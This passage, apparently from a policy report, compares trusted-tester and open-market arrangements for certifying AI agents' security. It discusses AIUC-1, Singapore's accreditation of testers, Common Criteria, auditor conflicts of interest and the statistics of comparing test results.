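Relying on a few testers also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. A break-in at a tester that serves five companies could expose secrets from all of them. The tester can limit the damage by keeping each client's data separate and returning or deleting it after the test.

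A shared tester can also miss the same flaw in every vendor's agent. Suppose each tester has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a type of attack. The chance that it is overlooked in all six vendors' agents is about 1 in 16,000 if the vendors use six independent testers, but 1 in 5 if they share one. The average number of agents with the flaw overlooked is the same, but a single tester makes it much more likely that nobody learns the attack exists. With three testers, the chance that all of them overlook it is 0.8%, provided they work independently. Three teams that hire from the same places and use the same attack software would offer less protection, so a scheme should include at least one tester with a different background.

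New testers may find it hard to join such a group, because they need access to build the reputation that would get them access. Anthropic's tiers offer one way in. SecureBio started with a pilot review in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so a tester might worry that a harsh report will hold it back. An independent panel could decide instead, based on how well testers do on reference agents with planted flaws. Any tester could then prove its skill before a vendor gave it access.

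Smaller vendors are the hardest to cover with a small set of trusted testers. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as its partners in piloting risk assessments. The hospital's appointment agents probably come from smaller companies that build on those firms' models. Trusted testers have little reason to spend scarce time on such products when the largest models may pose much greater dangers. Hospital groups could pool their money and hire a single tester to test every appointment agent on their shortlist. They would then choose the tester and the terms themselves, and could require vendors to allow testing as a condition of bidding.

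## Using an open market of accredited testers and certificates

A few trusted testers could not cover most of the companies that sell agents. If a team of three can test 12 agents a year, testing 3,000 a year would take 750 people. An open market could supply these people by letting any firm that meets the entry conditions test agents or audit their vendors. Each vendor would pick a firm from an approved list, and buyers would look for a certificate instead of reading a full report.

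Suppose both of the hospital's vendors now hold the same certificate, which each obtained through a different approved firm. The conclusions the hospital can draw depend on how much of the firms' work the certificate scheme has standardised.

### Four things a scheme can standardise

A scheme can standardize the requirements for agents, the tests, the testers' competence or the contents of the report. If it standardizes only one, the other three can still vary.

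| What the scheme fixes | What the hospital then knows | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Both agents had to meet the same list | How hard anyone tried to show that they don't |
| Tests | Both agents faced the same tasks and scoring rules | The skill of the people running them, and what the shared tests leave out |
| Testers' competence | Both testers reached a minimum standard | Tasks, effort, scoring, and skill above the minimum |
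| Report | Both testers disclosed the same details | Everything the details describe |

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises a separate standard for the firms that certify organisations against those requirements, with rules that include their competence and how they handle conflicts of interest. A national accreditation body then checks the certifiers. Aprio (2026), an American accounting firm, announced in July that the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. The hospital could reasonably trust Aprio to audit how a vendor manages AI, but both vendors could pass that audit without letting anyone test their agents by attacking them.

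Standard reports have the opposite limitation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators publish six types of contextual information with their results. If the testers had done this, the hospital might have seen at once that tester A made four times as many attacks as tester B, but it would still have had two results from unequal tests.

### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

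AIUC-1 is a certification standard for individual agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The July 2026 version has 51 active requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC attached the full text to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

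Certification starts with scoping. A vendor with several agents usually begins with the riskiest, according to *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for the audit firm Schellman. The agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment setting determine which requirements apply. The vendor must also write a risk taxonomy, which lists what could go wrong with the agent and how severe each failure would be. The taxonomy strongly influences the result because, under the requirements, outside testers must base the scope and methods of several tests on it.

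AIUC's staff then compare the vendor's policies, documentation and safeguards with the requirements, and help the vendor fill any gaps. The standard separates what a vendor should do from what it may do. For example, a vendor should restrict an agent to approved tools and limit how many transactions it can make, and may also require a person to approve sensitive actions. Two certified appointment agents could therefore differ in whether a receptionist has to confirm a cancellation.

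After the vendor fills the gaps, AIUC tests the agent. Six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. These cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's intended scope, unsafe use of tools, hallucinations (invented facts) and other serious risks from the vendor's taxonomy. Schellman (2026) says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. The vendor fixes the weaknesses that AIUC finds before the process continues, so an agent that failed badly at first can receive the same certificate as one that never failed.

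In the last step, an auditor accredited by AIUC checks the evidence against the requirements and writes a report. The report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate, as Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains. Sigman says the whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the vendor has a new audit every year.

### Who runs the tests after the AICPA arrangement

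On 19 October 2026, the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor reported that AIUC had partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American certified public accountants. The partners describe their offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that the offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used type of report in which an accountant examines a service company's controls. The partnership could bring many more accounting firms into the market.

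AIUC-1 has an open market for auditors, but AIUC still appears to run all the technical tests itself. When Sensiba became a fully accredited auditor on 4 November, two weeks after the announcement, it described the same division of work as Schellman had in February and AIUC had in July (Sensiba, 2026). The auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC carries out the technical evaluations. BSI, the British standards and certification body, also limits its part in AIUC-1 to auditing operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

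This arrangement helps the hospital because AIUC would have attacked both agents even if vendor A had hired Schellman and vendor B had hired Sensiba. The auditors might disagree about whether a policy document was good enough, but that wouldn't affect the attack results. However, the standard calls only for testing by "expert third parties". If AIUC later let other firms run the tests, the hospital would lose this advantage unless those firms used common test terms.

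Agents certified by the same tester may not have had the same tests. KPMG (2026) says that its certified agent platform, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 technical tests, while Schellman and Sensiba both mention thousands of scenarios or prompts. These counts may use different units, but suppose that AIUC ran 900 tests on agent A and 3,000 on agent B, split evenly among six kinds of risk, and that neither agent failed any. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate for each kind of risk could be as high as 2% for agent A and 0.6% for agent B.

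The risk taxonomies could cause a larger difference. Vendor A might list disclosing a diagnosis as a severe failure, so AIUC would write tests for it. If vendor B lists only the disclosure of passwords and payment details, AIUC might never test whether agent B reveals a diagnosis. The certificates may also refer to different versions of the standard, because AIUC updates it every quarter, as Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* notes.

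Even if the tests were identical, two certificates would only show that both agents had passed. To rank them, the hospital needs the technical results, which Sensiba says a vendor receives with its certificate. It should ask both vendors for the results from before and after repairs, the risk taxonomy and the latest quarterly retest. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends recording the exact configuration assessed, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, any open findings and the changes that would require a new assessment. With this record for both agents, the hospital could check whether the scopes match and whether either certificate is out of date.

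AIUC also tells financial institutions that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular deployment is properly configured. Likewise, if the hospital's IT staff connect a certified agent to a patient database that the tests did not cover, the test results may provide little evidence of how safe the agent is there.

### Zeltser's objections and AIUC's reply

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser raises three objections to the way AIUC-1 works. The first is that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. A vendor could certify a version with few permissions and sell a more powerful one under the same name. AIUC could address much of this objection by requiring vendors to publish the details it recommends recording. Buyers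 could then compare the certified configuration with the one on sale.

Zeltser also objects that vendors choose their auditors. Auditors who want repeat business have a reason not to look too closely. The Journal of Accountancy has reported similar concerns among accountants, who warn that promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports could damage quality and objectivity. As long as AIUC runs the tests, a lenient auditor can't directly lower an agent's attack success rate. The auditor matters more for requirements that a vendor can meet with paperwork, such as the requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Two vendors might both be certified even if one has a working safeguard and the other has only documented one.

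His most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and by Sigman's account it helps vendors fix gaps before testing them. A company that helped design a safeguard may find it awkward to report that it doesn't work. ANAB accredited Aprio under international rules that prohibit a certifier from consulting on the management systems it certifies.

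AIUC has another potential conflict of interest because its early investors include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). This doesn't show that AIUC favours agents built on Anthropic's models. But if agent A runs on Claude and agent B on a competitor's model, the hospital should know about the investment before it relies on AIUC to compare them.

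AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if certified agents caused damage. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, didn't have to repay investors when bonds they had rated highly failed. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each loss it bears. Suppose that passing a weak agent brings in $50,000 in fees and raises the chance of a $2 million claim by 3 percentage points. If AIUC bears the whole loss, passing the agent costs it $60,000 on average, which is more than the fees. If other insurers bear 90% of the loss, AIUC's average cost falls to $6,000, and it makes money by passing the agent.

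The incentive also works only for harm that leads to a claim. A breach of patient privacy might hurt people who never find out, and an uninsured agent can't cause AIUC an insurance loss. Even a careful insurer can accept a risky agent by charging a higher premium. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a good reason to measure risk accurately, but a weaker reason to tell the hospital what it has found.

AIUC could make its reply more convincing by publishing what share of losses it bears, how many certified agents it insures and how often they lead to claims. It could also have an outside body accredit its auditors and occasionally repeat its tests. In the meantime, buyers can use the technical results as evidence without accepting AIUC's judgement that they are good enough.

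### Singapore's accreditation of testers

Singapore has concentrated on the supply and competence of testers. A 2025 pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 testers, which is close to each vendor having its own tester. If each deployer worked with one tester, one tester examined two applications and the other 15 examined one each, so only one of the 136 possible pairs of applications shared a tester. Linking all the applications and testers into a single network would have taken at least 15 more tests.

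The organisers weren't trying to rank the applications, which did different jobs. They found that testers could rarely use a ready-made set of test data, and that what to test depended heavily on how the organisation used its application. Tailored tests suit a hospital checking its own agent, but a hospital comparing two agents would also need the common core.

On 14 October 2026, Singapore launched an accreditation programme with five firms. It recognises specific testing abilities for one year at a time. The hospital can therefore check that a firm has shown competence in the kind of testing it needs, rather than rely on the firm's general reputation in AI. The short term is sensible because attack techniques become outdated quickly, although firms will have to requalify every year.

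Singapore also released a starter kit for testing agents, which addresses how testing is done, while accreditation addresses who does it. Two firms that start from the same kit will probably produce more similar results than two that start without one. But a buyer can compare their scores only if both firms use the same tasks, attack budget and scoring rules.

### Why accredited testers can still report different scores

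Accreditation sets a minimum standard, and accredited testers can differ greatly above it. Suppose an accreditor plants 20 flaws in an agent and accredits any tester that finds at least 12. One tester finds 12 and another finds 19. Both deserve accreditation, and a buyer is better off with either than with a tester that would have found three. But if vendors A and B have equally flawed agents and each hires one of these testers, the vendor with the stronger tester will look much worse.

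An accreditor might also see only a firm's best work. Sensiba gained full accreditation for AIUC-1 after AIUC observed it auditing Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. Observing a real audit is a good way to check whether a firm can do the job, but it reveals little about how thorough the firm will be when it is unobserved and a client wants to finish quickly. A scheme could instead use the reference agents discussed earlier in proficiency tests disguised as ordinary work.

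An open market also gives vendors more testers to choose from, which can cancel out the benefit of accreditation. As calculated earlier, a vendor that picks the most favourable of three testers gains about 0.85 standard deviations on average, or 3.4 points if testers' results have a standard deviation of 4 points. If accreditation halves the standard deviation to 2 points but the number of testers grows to 16, a vendor that picks the most favourable one gains about 3.5 points on average.

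This calculation assumes that the vendor knows each tester's habits. Most vendors won't at first, but they will learn as they share experiences and consultants begin to recommend firms. The scheme could remove the advantage by assigning testers at random from those with the right skills. Testers would still differ, but the differences would be as likely to hurt a vendor as to help it.

### What happened with Common Criteria

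Governments have already built a large market of licensed security testers around Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. Countries created the standard in the 1990s so that a vendor would not need a separate evaluation for every government that might buy its product. About 30 countries now accept certificates under a mutual recognition arrangement, although only some of them issue any.

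The vendor writes a document called a security target, which defines the product, the threats and the security functions that the evaluation will cover. It then hires a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product. A national certification body oversees the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The certificate can be used in other countries because laboratories follow common requirements and a common evaluation method, and certification bodies in different countries check one another's procedures. The security target is also normally public, so a foreign buyer can see what the laboratory examined.

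Portability means that another government accepts the certificate without repeating the evaluation, not that two certified products are equally secure. Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product. A product with a narrow security target can get a high level without being tested against the attacks that worry a buyer. For example, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. Its requirements assumed a well-managed group of users who weren't hostile and needed protection only against casual or accidental attempts to break security, whereas a company connecting Windows 2000 to the internet also faced deliberate attacks.

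Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that because vendors chose the laboratory, they had an incentive to look for the one that would test their product least strictly. The government's certification body limits this by questioning weak work. But an official who reviews a laboratory's report can more easily notice a missing step than an attack that nobody thought of.

Until 2014, the member countries recognised certificates up to EAL4. Since then, they have generally recognised only the first two levels, unless the evaluation followed a shared set of requirements for that type of product. Experts from governments, laboratories and vendors write these requirements together, with specific testing activities for products such as network devices. The countries had found that a common method was not enough to make deeper evaluations consistent, and that laboratories needed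 more detailed instructions for each type of product. An agent scheme could likewise have one shared set of requirements for email assistants and another for coding agents.

This consistency was slow and expensive to achieve. Deeper evaluations often took a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Each certificate applied to a particular version, and some products were out of date by the time they were certified. A vendor that changes its agent every month couldn't work this way. It would need a short automated test after each change, and another round of testing by human attackers whenever the model, tools or permissions changed substantially. AIUC's quarterly retests suit agents better than a traditional Common Criteria evaluation does, although an agent can change several times in a quarter.

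### Gains and burdens of an open market

The table compares the two ways of organising tests, assuming that each trusted tester examines several vendors and that vendors in the open market choose their own accredited firm.

| | A few trusted testers | An open market |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Limited by the staff of a few organisations | Can grow with demand |
| Comparing scores | Easier, if the testers get equal access and use the same terms | Difficult without common tests and links between testers |
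| Specialist knowledge | Strong on the largest models | Firms can specialise in fields such as health care |
| Small vendors | Often have to wait or go without | Can buy a test if they can afford it |
| Missed flaws | One gap in a tester's methods can affect many agents | Gaps vary more, unless firms buy the same attack software |
| Pressure to be lenient | A tester may fear losing access to the next model | A tester may fear losing its client to a gentler firm |
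| Oversight | Buyers can learn the record of each tester | Somebody has to check many firms and remove the bad ones |
| Confidential data | A break-in could expose several vendors | A break-in exposes fewer vendors, but more firms need protection |

The best reasons for an open market are specialisation and capacity. A firm that tests only hospital software might think to test an appointment agent with an email from a patient's estranged spouse, which a team that specialises in frontier models could miss. A hospital could also find a firm when it needs one, rather than wait for METR to decide to test appointment software.

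Small vendors gain access to testing, but they have fewer customers to spread the fees across. If a test costs $40,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers can recover the cost at $40 each, while one with 10 customers must charge each $4,000. A regulator that made testing compulsory without reducing this cost could push small vendors out of the market. A scheme could charge according to revenue, or let vendors with similar agents share the cost of preparing common tests.

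Competing certificates add to the cost and make comparison harder. A vendor may already need SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 to satisfy different customers. BSI, which audits controls for AIUC-1, launched its own schemes in October 2026. If vendor A has one certificate and vendor B has another, the hospital still has two favourable documents based on different tests. AIUC says institutions should be free to accept equivalent methods, provided that the scope, the assessor's competence and independence, the testing methods, the findings and the limitations are transparent. This is a reasonable basis for accepting different certificates as evidence that a vendor meets a threshold, but not for ranking vendors, because two transparent methods can still measure different things.

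The law will soon create more demand for auditors. Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to have annual independent audits starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This requirement probably won't cover the vendors of the hospital's appointment agents, but it may help them indirectly by persuading more firms to hire and train AI specialists. However, a company that has to buy an audit has a reason to look for the cheapest one that satisfies the law, so Illinois will need to supervise the auditors as well as the developers.

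Accountants already have a system for checking one another's work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has told peer reviewers how to identify risks in SOC 2 engagements. A peer reviewer can read an auditor's files and find that the auditor accepted a policy without checking whether anyone followed it. Reading files is less useful for checking tests that attack agents, because a tester's files could be complete and still not show an attack the tester didn't think of. To find that attack, a reviewer would have to attack the agent again.

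Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that existing approaches to AI auditing can be harmful as well as insufficient. A board that sets audit standards could help an open market if it were independent of both the vendors and the testers competing for their business. It would also need the power to suspend testers, because otherwise strict testers would have little protection against losing business to lenient ones.

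### Designs that combine the two

A scheme can use different arrangements for different parts of the work. AIUC-1 already gives the audits to a few accredited firms and the technical tests to a single tester. A version with fewer conflicts of interest would keep that division but have separate organisations set the standard, run the tests, issue the certificates and provide the insurance. The insurer could still use the test results to set premiums, and it would have a reason to complain if the tester missed too much.

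Alternatively, a small set of trusted testers could run the common core for every agent of a given type, while accredited firms do the product-specific work. The core is mostly automated, so a few organisations could cover many more agents than by attacking each one by hand.

Trusted testers could also act as referees. Accredited firms would do all the ordinary testing, and a referee would repeat part of the work on one agent in ten, chosen at random. A firm with 15 clients a year would have a 79% chance of being checked at least once a year. If the referee wrote new attacks and found far more failures than the firm had, the scheme could examine the firm's other reports or suspend it. This would discourage careless work, but small differences between competent firms would remain, and a ranking would still need a common core or several reference agents.

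Whoever designs the scheme should also decide who pays the tester. Vendors could pay a fixed fee into a shared fund, which the scheme could use to pay the qualified firm it assigns to each agent. A vendor then couldn't reward a lenient firm with another contract. It could object to a firm that worked for a competitor, but it couldn't keep asking for a different firm until it got the one it wanted. Firms would still compete, because the scheme could give more work to those that did well on hidden checks.

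The hospital could do this most quickly by writing these conditions into its purchase terms. It could accept only testers accredited for attacks on agents, pick one of them at random, and have that firm run the same core tests on both products. Each vendor could then add a specialist report or a certificate. The hospital would rank the agents on the shared tests alone and check the additional documents for reasons to reject the top-ranked agent.
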